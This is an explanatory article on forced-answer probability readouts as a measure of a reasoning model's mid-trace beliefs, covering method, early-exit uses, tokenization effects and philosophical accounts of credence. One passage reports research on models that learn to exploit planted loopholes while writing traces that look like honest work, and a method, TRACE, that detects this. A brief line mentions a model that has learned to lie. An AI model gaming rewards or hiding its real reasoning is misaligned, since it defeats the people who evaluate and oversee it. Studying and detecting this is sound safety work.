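# Forced-Answer Probabilities as a Measure of What a Language Model Believes Mid-Reasoning

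## How a forced-answer readout works

A forced-answer readout measures which answer a language model favors before it has finished reasoning. The experimenter cuts the model's reasoning short, appends a fixed phrase such as "the final answer is", and records the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as the next piece of text. Many researchers treat those probabilities as the model's belief at that moment. The technique is also called early answering, forced answering or forced answer completion. It is appealing largely because it needs no extra training and gives a number at any point in the reasoning. Whether that number should be called a belief is a separate question, partly because "belief" can mean more than one thing here.

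### Tokens, probabilities and traces

A large language model handles text as tokens: short chunks such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. It has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given some text (the context), the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

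Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same context can lead to different texts.

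Answers longer than one token have probabilities too, by the chain rule. If the answer *a* consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and *c* is the context, then

P(*a* | *c*) = P(*a*₁ | *c*) × P(*a*₂ | *c*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *c*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the tokenizer splits "120" into "12" and "0". If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5, and gives "0" a probability of 0.9 after "12", then "120" has a probability of 0.45. Such products soon become tiny, so people usually add the logarithms instead to get the answer's log-probability. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

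Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout: the question, a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning itself, a marker that closes it, and the final answer. The text between the two markers, called the trace, often runs past 5,000 tokens, whereas an older model told to think step by step would write a few hundred. Each token of the trace becomes context for everything after it, so the probabilities of the possible answers can shift as the trace grows.

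### The procedure

The experimenter usually starts with a finished trace and chooses where to cut it. There is no standard cut point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cuts after every sentence, while *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) cuts every 64 tokens. The model then receives the question and the trace up to the cut.

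Next the experimenter inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, possibly in the middle of a calculation. Normally the model produces this marker itself when it moves on to its answer.

The answer prefix follows the marker and has to match the model's expected answer format. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the opening of a JSON record, up to the quotation mark before the answer letter. They chose the prompts that most often made their models answer immediately with one of the four letters. For numerical problems, Datta and colleagues opened the LaTeX box in which the model had been told to put its result. For questions about which software tool to use, they wrote the start of a tool call, up to the tool's name. The wording of the prefix can change the answer. When Mo and colleagues used two different prefixes at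 the same cut points, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

With the prefix in place, one run of the model gives the distribution over the next token, and the experimenter looks up the probabilities of the candidate answers, say the letters A to D. These rarely sum to one, since the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as a space, a line break or the word "The". Their sum is the option mass, and dividing each candidate's probability by it makes them sum to one. Boppana and colleagues did this by applying the softmax to the four letters' logits alone, which gives the same result because the sum over the full vocabulary cancels out. They collected a letter's logit only if the letter was among the 20 most probable next tokens. With either method, the option mass can't be recovered from the rescaled probabilities.

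Finally, the experimenter removes the marker and prefix, leaving the original trace unchanged, and repeats the process at the next cut point. This gives a curve of each candidate's probability along the trace. Keeping only the top answer at each point gives what Datta and colleagues call an answer trajectory, which starts with the answer the model gives before any reasoning. Each reading takes little compute because the computer can reuse its earlier work on the trace. Wang and colleagues estimate that a reading taken straight after the closing marker takes about as much compute as generating one more token.

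This example uses invented numbers to show a readout's output for a question with four options. Each cell contains the probability before and after rescaling.

| Cut point | A | B | C | D | Option mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.45 | 0.06 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Halfway | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Just before the end | 0.019 → 0.02 | 0.038 → 0.04 | 0.874 → 0.92 | 0.019 → 0.02 | 0.95 |

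The top answer is B at the first two cut points and C at the last. Between the first and second rows, B's raw probability more than doubles, but its rescaled probability rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. The raw probability rose mostly because the model became more likely to produce any answer letter, which a plot of the rescaled probabilities would not show.

### Letters, strings and short generated answers

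Scoring answer letters, as in the example, is the simplest variant because each candidate is a single token, so one run of the model scores them all. Datta and colleagues extended the method to numbers by keeping only problems whose correct answer is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

Where there are no letters, the experimenter can score a whole answer string with the chain rule. *LIFT* (2025) contains an example, a measure of how much an answer depends on the later part of a trace:

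log P(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − log P(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *q* is the question, *a* the answer and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the steps of the trace. A large difference means that step *i* and what followed it made the answer much more probable. This scoring can use a single string, such as the reference answer, with no candidate set to rescale over. But the experimenter has to know the string in advance and choose one way of writing the answer, even though equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "one half" have separate probabilities.

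The third variant lets the model write a short answer and scores it. The best-known case is DEER, the early-exit method that Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. DEER takes the probability of the most probable token at each position in the trial answer and averages these probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70, but the probability of the whole answer, by the chain rule, is 0.24. One doubtful token in a long answer barely lowers the average, even if it is a digit that determines whether the answer is correct. Other researchers use only the text of the answer and ignore the probabilities. Mo and colleagues, for instance, let the model write up to 32 tokens at each cut point and checked whether successive answers agreed.

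### Early answering in 2023

Most of this work goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer or only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per problem. They cut each piece off after every sentence, and also tested the model with no reasoning. At each cut, they asked for "the single, most likely answer", wrote the start of the model's reply up to an opening bracket, and read the probability of each answer choice as the next token. They then counted how often the early answer matched the answer after the full reasoning.

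How often the reasoning changed the answer varied widely by task. It did so more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of grade-school science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning was largely unrelated to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, this dependence was second only to AQuA's, yet the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

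These traces averaged only four sentences, and the models had no special markers around their reasoning. The measure was also the rate of matching answers across a whole task. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) turned it into a score for each trace, using probabilities instead of counting answers as right or wrong. Reasoning models then produced traces thousands of tokens long, which made it worthwhile to plot a curve along a single trace.

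### What researchers use it for now

One use of forced answers is to estimate when a model settles on its answer. In the experiments of Datta and colleagues, the forced answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. They conclude that much of the trace is explanation written after the decision. The results varied widely by task, however. The forced answer stayed the same throughout in about 98% of traces when the model had to choose a tool, but in only about 19% when it had to solve a numerical problem. The estimate also depends on how brief changes are counted. Forced answers often flip to another option and back within three sentences, so the researchers accepted a new answer only once it had held for several steps. On the numerical problems, this smoothing moved the last change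 earlier, which increased the text after it from about 850 tokens to about 1,190.

Boppana and colleagues found a similar split by difficulty in two much larger models. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers predicted the model's final answer well from the beginning of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers were much less predictive at first and improved gradually.

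The main practical use of forced-answer readouts has become saving money by stopping the reasoning early when the model already has its answer. When the model produces a word such as "Wait", which tends to mark a change of direction in the trace, DEER replaces it with an answer prefix, lets the model write a trial answer and computes the average described above. Unlike the standard procedure, DEER leaves the reasoning block open during the trial. If the average exceeds a threshold, DEER closes the block and the model gives its final answer. Otherwise, DEER deletes the trial answer and the trace continues from where it was. In the conference version, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested DEER on 11 models and 10 benchmarks. Traces became 19.1% to 80.1% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 0.3% to 5.0%.

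Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so for them DEER adds a second condition to the confidence score. After the trial answer, the model must itself produce the marker that closes the reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tests the two conditions separately on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and reports higher accuracy with the marker alone than with the confidence score alone. Wang and colleagues don't use trial answers. They insert the closing marker, measure the entropy of the next token (how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary), and stop the reasoning once the entropy stabilizes. This cut token use by 12% to 22% on two mathematics benchmarks without loss of accuracy.

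Another rule, which seems to need less computation, is to stop when several forced answers in a row agree. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of it on competition mathematics, and none met any of their three combined targets for accuracy and token savings, which were set in advance. DEER met all three, and at the strictest it saved 28% of the tokens while losing a third of a percentage point in accuracy. Part of the difference comes from where DEER interrupts the reasoning to force an answer. But with the same cut points and an accuracy loss of at most one point, the agreement rules saved at most 0.2% of tokens, while a rule based on DEER's confidence score saved 13.9%. So the probability carries information that the top answer alone does not, at least for mathematics problems and models of the size they studied.

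Forced answers can also expose shortcuts. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with planted loopholes, such as the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The resulting traces can look like honest work. Their method, TRACE, cuts each trace at set percentages of its length, closes the reasoning, samples answers and records the average reward they would earn. A model that exploits the loophole can earn the reward even when its trace is cut early, so its reward curve rises sooner and the area under it is larger. TRACE flags a response when this area exceeds the average for the same model before training. On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached a detection score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) close to 1.0, against about 0.7 for another language model that read the traces. On programming problems,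 TRACE scored 0.6 and the model reading the traces scored below 0.1.

The same kind of number also serves as a training signal. *P2S* (2026) sets the reward for the last step of a trace to the log-probability of the reference answer given the whole trace.

### Three things "belief" could mean

In the halfway row of the table, B is at 0.50. This might mean that the model would pick B about half the time if it were stopped there and made to choose a letter immediately. This stop-now answer is close to what the procedure measures directly. The number might instead be a forecast that half of the finished traces would end in B if the model continued from there many times without interruption. Or it might mean that B has an even chance of being correct, which is a claim about the question rather than about what the model will write.

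Different uses of the readout rely on different assumptions. TRACE tests whether the model could already get the reward, so it needs only the stop-now answer. Anyone using the readout to tell when the model made a decision must also assume that the stop-now answer shows where the trace is heading. An early-exit rule needs the stop-now answer to be about as likely to be right as the answer the model would have reached by continuing.

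On one MATH-500 problem, Mo and colleagues got the answer 37 from ten consecutive readouts, but when the model was allowed to continue, it reached the correct answer, 46. The readouts accurately recorded what the model would have answered if stopped, but they predicted neither its final answer nor the correct one. Under a rule that stopped the model once twelve consecutive readouts agreed, 216 stops, about one in nine, gave an answer that the full trace later abandoned. The full trace changed a wrong answer to the right one in 155 of these cases, one wrong answer to another in 45, and a right answer to a wrong one in 16.

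## What the probability could mean: formal arguments

The stop-now answer and the forecast of the final answer are both probability distributions over the same answers, so they are easy to mix up. Let *x* be the question, *c* the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *s* the text the experimenter inserts at the cut point, meaning the closing marker and the answer prefix. The forced distribution is

*q*ₖ(*a*) = P(*a* | *x*, *c*, *s*)

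and the free-continuation distribution is

*p*ₖ(*a*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*, *c*) × P(*a* | *x*, *c*, *r*)

where *r* runs over every way the model might finish its reasoning from the cut point. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define *p*ₖ in this way. Each possible ending contributes the probability that the model writes it, times the probability that the model then answers *a*. Neither formula mentions the correct answer, so neither number is by definition the probability of being right.

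### How the two distributions are related

The two distributions condition on different text, and no law of probability makes them equal. They do have one exact connection, because the model might happen to write *s* next of its own accord. If *w* is the probability of that, and *u*ₖ is the distribution of final answers over all the other continuations, then

*p*ₖ(*a*) = *w* × *q*ₖ(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × *u*ₖ(*a*)

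provided that both distributions use the same sampling settings and the experimenter has not rescaled *q*ₖ. It follows that *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ can differ by at most 1 − *w*. If the model was about to stop and use exactly those words, *w* is close to one and the readout is a good forecast. In the middle of a calculation, *w* may be one in a million, and the formula then puts no useful limit on the difference. The two may still agree, but that would be a fact about the particular model, which someone has to check.

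Checking takes a lot of compute. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate *p*ₖ by sampling 16 continuations from every sixteenth token of a trace and counting the final answers. A trace of 480 tokens has 31 such cut points and needs 496 continuations, while a forced readout would need 31 short runs. The number of tokens generated grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, since a longer trace has more cut points and longer continuations from each. An advantage of sampling is that different ways of writing the same number count together, because a parser converts each written answer to a standard form before the counting.

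They call the sequence *p*₀, *p*₁, … an answer-distribution trajectory. Unlike an entropy curve, it shows which answer has the probability. A trace that stays at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B has the same entropy as one that stays at 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. They compute the effective number of competing answers, how often the leading answer changes, how far the distribution moves between cut points, and when one answer passes a threshold and stays above it. They also sort traces by what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue" it starts behind and ends in the lead, and in an "escape" it starts in the lead and loses it. Across 16 open models and four sets of questions, traces by the same model on the same set varied more on every measure than the averages for different models or sets did.

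Some of that movement is noise, though. Two separate 16-sample estimates of an unchanging 50–50 split will differ by 0.14 on average.

### What the total-variation inequality proves

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compare the two distributions on the correct answer, *a*\*. They use the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of answers, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. "The answer is *a*\*" is one such event, so the difference on that event can't exceed the largest difference:

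*p*ₖ(*a*\*) − *q*ₖ(*a*\*) ≤ *d*(free, forced)

This result turns a measured gap in accuracy into a minimum for how much the inserted text changes the model's output. If free continuations reach the correct answer 80% of the time and forced answers reach it 30% of the time, the two distributions are at least 0.5 apart.

The accuracy gap can be small even when the total-variation distance is large. Suppose A is correct, and the free probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, while the forced ones are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The accuracy gap is only 0.1, but the total-variation distance is 0.5, and the most likely answer is A in the free distribution and B in the forced one. A small accuracy gap therefore doesn't show that the readout is a good forecast.

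Two details of the study weaken the link between the inequality and the measured gaps, which reached 54 points or more for some models a tenth of the way through the trace. First, Wang and Zhu produce the forced answer by greedy decoding, so on each problem it is either right or wrong. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are identical, with 0.45 on the correct answer and 0.55 on a wrong one, greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, while free continuations are right 45% of the time. The decoding rule alone creates this 45-point gap. On problems where the correct answer has the 0.55, the error goes the other way, so the errors may partly cancel over a benchmark.

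Wang and Zhu estimate *p*ₖ from eight continuations and cite Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the probability that an average of *N* samples misses the true value by *ε* or more at no more than 2e^(−2*Nε*²). They state that an average of eight samples falls within 0.25 of the true value at least 91% of the time, but the formula guarantees only 26%. The exact binomial probability is higher, about 93% when the true value is 0.5 and 88% when it is 0.3, but the 91% figure still doesn't hold in general. Their formal guarantee for stopping a trace early relies on the same figure.

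Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show its cause. Wang and Zhu propose that the model's internal state already encodes the answer, and that the inserted text disrupts the computation and draws out whatever looks most like an answer at that point. Their subtitle is stronger: "Models know the answer before they can say it". But the gap would also appear if the model had not yet worked out the answer and did so during the free continuation.

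One of their examples fits this second explanation at least as well. The problem is to find the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), where *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ, and the correct answer is 256. A tenth of the way through the trace, all eight free continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is *f*(*f*(1)), a value from halfway through the calculation. The model may have had 256 stored somewhere and the prefix failed to bring it out, or it may have done only half of the calculation by then and finished it in the continuations.

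A general problem with treating *p*ₖ as a belief is that it credits the model with computation it has not yet done. Someone about to multiply 37 by 48 on paper will almost certainly arrive at 1,776, but that doesn't mean they believe beforehand that the product is 1,776. Wang and Zhu's control experiment suggests that early in a trace, much of *p*ₖ reflects computation the model has yet to do. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, free continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote of eight traces started from scratch. So the first tenth of the trace added little to what the model could do with the question alone.

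They also argue from information theory that the internal state carries at least as much information about the correct answer as the free continuations do, and that these carry at least as much as the forced answer. The second step doesn't follow from the theorem they cite, because the forced answer isn't computed from the free continuations. More importantly, this measure of information ignores the work needed to extract it. The question "What is 37 × 48?" already determines the answer, so the measure can't distinguish an answer the model has from one it could work out.

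### Why a forecast cannot drift

The free-continuation distribution has a property that the forced one may lack. Every way of finishing the trace begins with some next step *t*, so the sum that defines *p*ₖ can be sorted by that step:

*p*ₖ(*a*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *x*, *c*) × *p*ₖ₊₁(*a* | *t*)

The right-hand side is the average of the next forecast, weighted by how likely the model is to write each step. The current forecast therefore equals the expected value of the next one. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. It can rise or fall at any step, but given only the trace so far, the expected change is zero.

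Suppose the model has two equally likely next steps. It would end with answer B 90% of the time after step 1 and 30% of the time after step 2. Then *p*ₖ(B) must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The forced probability at the same cut point could be anything from 0 to 1, regardless of its values after each step. The forced values below are invented.

| Probability of B | At the cut point | After step 1 | After step 2 | Average after the step |
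|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Forced answer (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The difference arises because *p* is the probability of the same event throughout the trace, that the final answer is B. With *q*, the event changes at every cut point, from "the model answers B if stopped after 100 tokens" to "the model answers B if stopped after 101 tokens". A later stop gives the model more finished work to use. If the next step is certain to carry out the multiplication that settles the problem, *q* for the correct answer will probably rise however the model words that step, and an observer could predict the rise.

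Answer probabilities can drift even without reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and compute the exact probability of each option before each answer. The event changes each time, because the probabilities are always for the model's next answer. The martingale property would require the expected probabilities at every later answer to equal the current ones, but with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the expected probabilities drifted over about the first five answers before settling.

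For *p*, the property holds only if the trace and the continuations come from the same sampling procedure. It fails if the experimenter keeps only traces that ended correctly, because *p* for the correct answer then tends to rise. It holds trivially under greedy decoding, where the model has only one possible continuation and *p* for one answer therefore stays at 1 throughout.

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast can move. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares over a trace is at most *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), which is never more than 0.25. A curve that swings by 0.6 four times has a sum of 1.44. A single trace may exceed the limit by chance, but if the average over many traces is far above 0.25, the curve can't be a forecast of the final answer. This matters for forced readouts because of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues saw.

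However, passing such a test would prove little, because a readout that stayed at 0.5 throughout would pass, and so would the forecast for a model that always ends with the same wrong answer.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the property as a standard of rationality, under which the expected change in a belief should be zero whatever the current belief is. It applies this standard to the opinions a model expresses in its text, as rated by a second model, rather than to forced probabilities. The standard needs some care when applied to reasoning about a fixed problem, because a Bayesian changes a belief when new evidence arrives, and a model working through a multiplication receives none. The model only works out what follows from the question, and a perfect reasoner would have been certain from the start. A predictable rise in *q* may simply mean that the model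 is making progress towards the answer.

### What a credence would have to be

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, take credences to be real mental states that help to explain behavior, and think it plausible but unproven that language models have them. They also ask, more practically, whether anyone could read a credence from token probabilities. Doing so would require some way to connect the two, because a credence is about a proposition, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, while a token probability is about a piece of text.

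Keeling and Street try three ways of connecting a model's credence to its output probabilities. The simplest equates the credence with the probability of "Yes" after the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", but this leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same. The second adds up the probabilities of all these words. Some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to one. The third divides the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no, much as a forced-answer readout rescales over its candidate set. Keeling and Street reject this as well, because it excludes not only "triangle" but also "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the question. They also see no obvious way to combine, say, 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" into one number.

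Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend almost exactly the formula that Keeling and Street reject:

credence in *P* = assent / (assent + dissent)

Assent is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes to "Is it the case that *P*?", and dissent is the same for no. The definitions deliberately exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure", which report the speaker's own confidence. A rational speaker's report should match the credence, so the report shouldn't help to define it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "probably", but the resulting credence doesn't show how much probability falls on other answers. A model with 75% on yes and 25% on no gets a credence of 0.75, and so does a model with 3% on yes, 1% on no and 96% on "I can't tell yet". The second case may be the more accurate picture of a model halfway through a trace,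 and only the option mass would reveal it.

Wording is a harder problem for both the formula and the readout. Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and that choosing one wording over the other is arbitrary. They similarly object that estimates from repeated sampling depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. They tentatively suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the distribution, so by this standard their *p*ₖ is somewhat distorted. A forced readout from the unmodified probabilities avoids this distortion.

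Hofweber and colleagues add the condition that a belief must be held to a standard of truth. A model trained only to predict text is instead held to the standard of matching its data, whether or not the data is true. In their view such a model has no beliefs, but further training that rewards truthfulness can give it some. If they are right, a reasoning model rewarded only for the answer at the end of a full trace has had no comparable pressure to give true answers when someone cuts it off early. The argument would then support treating the final answer as a belief more strongly than it supports treating *q*ₖ as one.

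### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in patterns of activation that a probe could read. They set four requirements, each of which can be met to a degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These don't apply directly to a forced readout, which is behavior rather than an internal representation, but they are still a fair test of whether the readout could stand in for such a representation.

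Accuracy means that the supposed beliefs should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. The results of Boppana and colleagues suggest that forced readouts do well on recall questions. An early wrong readout on a hard problem doesn't count against the method, because nobody expects the model to know the answer before working it out. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. Once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

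Coherence requires that beliefs roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves the belief unchanged. The usual argument for the probability laws is that breaking them reduces accuracy whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation can be scored by adding up their squared distances from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so that lower is better. They score 0.34 if the statement is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to one, score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases.

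A rescaled readout sums to one because the experimenter divided by the total, so the sum is not evidence of coherence. Consistency under rewording is the real test, and early readouts do badly on it, as Mo and colleagues found when they changed the answer prefix. The readouts' failure to be a martingale counts less against them, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also cohere over time, and Hofweber and colleagues think that Bayesian rules for updating don't yet apply to language models, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model.

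Uniformity requires that one method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, so that researchers can trust it on questions whose answers they don't know. The forced readout is fairly uniform, since the same procedure works for chemistry and history as long as the prefix suits the answer format.

The readout is least able to meet the fourth requirement, use, which is that a belief should help determine what the model does next. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by changing the model's internal representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false and seeing whether it stops recommending an umbrella for the rain. A forced readout offers nothing comparable to change, because the experimenter deletes the inserted text after each reading, so the number never enters the computation that produces the rest of the trace. The number might share a cause with something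 the model does use, but establishing that would take an experiment on the model's internals.

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models partly because, in 2024, the models displayed too little behavior to support conclusions about belief. They noted, for example, that models did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single hidden set of beliefs could account for a model's various outputs, and concludes that it can do so well for highly capable models, but not always for early ones. It doesn't try to settle whether these are beliefs in the philosopher's sense. Its approach suggests a demanding test for a mid-trace readout, which is whether a probability of 0.8 on B also predicts other behavior, such as whether the model will check B again, hedge about it or act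 on it.

### When the stop-now answer is the right quantity

The stop-now answer is real despite these objections. A model can be disposed to answer B if interrupted even if nobody interrupts it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The readout measures that disposition directly. If a credence is just a disposition to assent, a view close to what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", there may be nothing more to the model's credence than this disposition. They accept that the approach fails in one important case, a model that has learned to lie, because its answers no longer follow its beliefs.

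For some purposes, *q*ₖ is also the right quantity to measure. If a system cuts off reasoning at a token limit, or lets the user request an immediate answer, its designer needs to know what the model will say at that moment. A high *p*ₖ doesn't help in these cases, because the model won't finish its reasoning.

The stop-now answer also distinguishes the work a model has done from the work it has yet to do better than *p*ₖ does. If forced answers at the 10% mark are right far more often than guessing would explain, the model must already have most of what it needs by then, since the prefix leaves it almost no room for further reasoning. TRACE relies on this inference. A wrong forced answer is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the answer or the prefix may have failed to bring it out. The comparison with guessing also matters, since Wang and Zhu report that 9% to 16% of their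 forced answers were correct even on problems they had classed as unsolvable for the model.

A disposition is a tendency to respond to something specific, here the inserted text. A probability measured with one prefix may not describe a system that interrupts its model with a different one, so a designer who wants to predict the system's answers should measure with the wording and decoding settings that the system uses.

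## Scoring experiments on tokenization and answer length

Even with a fixed answer prefix and fixed decoding settings, the experimenter has to decide which tokens count as answer B. Most readouts score one token sequence per candidate, but the model can usually write the same answer with other sequences, and a readout that ignores them misses their probability. When answers are longer than one token, differences in length also bias the comparison, because each additional token usually lowers a sequence's total probability.

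### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer's vocabulary contains overlapping pieces, so the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), the pieces are "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab", and the word "cab" can be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 for "Hello, world" with the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

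A standard tokenizer always produces the same one of these, the canonical tokenization, and models learn from text in that form. But the softmax function never gives a token zero probability, so a model can also write the text in any of the other ways. The full probability of a text is therefore a sum:

P(text) = Σₜ P(*t*)

where *t* runs over every token sequence that spells the text. Researchers call this marginalizing over tokenizations. If they score only the canonical sequences, the probabilities of all possible texts can add up to less than one, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out.

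### The space before the letter

For multiple-choice answers, the most important tokenization detail is whether a space precedes the letter. Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" and " A". As an invented example, suppose that after the prefix a model gives " A" a probability of 0.40, "A" 0.02, " B" 0.30 and "B" 0.18.

| Tokens scored | A | B | A and B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a space | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
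| Without a space | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
| Both, added up | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 and 0.53 |

Scoring only the spaced letters puts A ahead, but summing the probabilities of each letter's two spellings puts B ahead. The model would answer A with greedy decoding, because " A" is the most probable single token. With sampling at temperature 1, it would answer B more often, 48% of the time compared with 42% for A. The sum is therefore the better estimate of the stop-now answer under sampling, and it needs no extra runs, since all four probabilities come from the same one. "A" and " A" are different texts, not two tokenizations of one text, so the experimenter has to add their probabilities deliberately.

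The error in a curve along the trace depends on what share of each candidate's full probability the readout captures. In the example, the spaced letters capture 95% of the probability of A (0.40 out of 0.42) but only 63% of the probability of B (0.30 out of 0.48). If these shares stay the same along the trace, the log-odds of A against B, ln(P(A)/P(B)), are too high by 0.42 at every cut point. The log-odds curve keeps its shape, but B appears to overtake A later than it does. If all candidates have the same share, rescaling removes the error.

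The curve changes shape if the shares change. Suppose the full probability of B stays at 0.48, but more and more of it moves from "B" to " B" as the model settles into a format. The scored probability of B then climbs from 0.30 towards 0.48, which looks like growing confidence in B although only the split between the two spellings has changed.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much the space matters in 15 open models on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers either ended the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the spaced letters, or added a space to the prompt and read those of the bare letters, rescaling the probabilities in both cases. All 15 models were more accurate with the spaced letters, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. It was enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B from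 second place to first, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On other benchmarks, the gap reached 11.7 points.

The probabilities changed as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 2.6 points with the bare letters to 0.5 with the spaced ones, but it rose for three of the 15 models. The prompts differed as well as the tokens, and the experiment didn't test summing the probabilities of the spellings.

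The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B with step-by-step reasoning before its answer, which is closer to a readout at the end of a trace. The accuracy gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant, but the calibration error was still 6.4 with the bare letters and 3.8 with the spaced ones. After reasoning, the space hardly affected which letter had the highest probability, but it still affected the probabilities themselves. The researchers took no readings midway through the reasoning. If the gap narrows gradually during the reasoning, the choice of token changes the shape of the curve as well as its height.

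Some formats avoid the problem. When the researchers labeled the options 1 to 4, the two conventions gave identical results, because Llama's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and "1". A prefix can also end in a character that shouldn't be followed by a space, such as the opening bracket that Lanham and colleagues used or the quotation mark that Boppana and colleagues used. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating language models, puts a space before each letter in the list of options as well as before the letter in the answer, so that both are the same token. In *Mind the Gap*, this only narrowed the gap for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.5 points to 1.4.

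### Prefixes and answers that end inside a token

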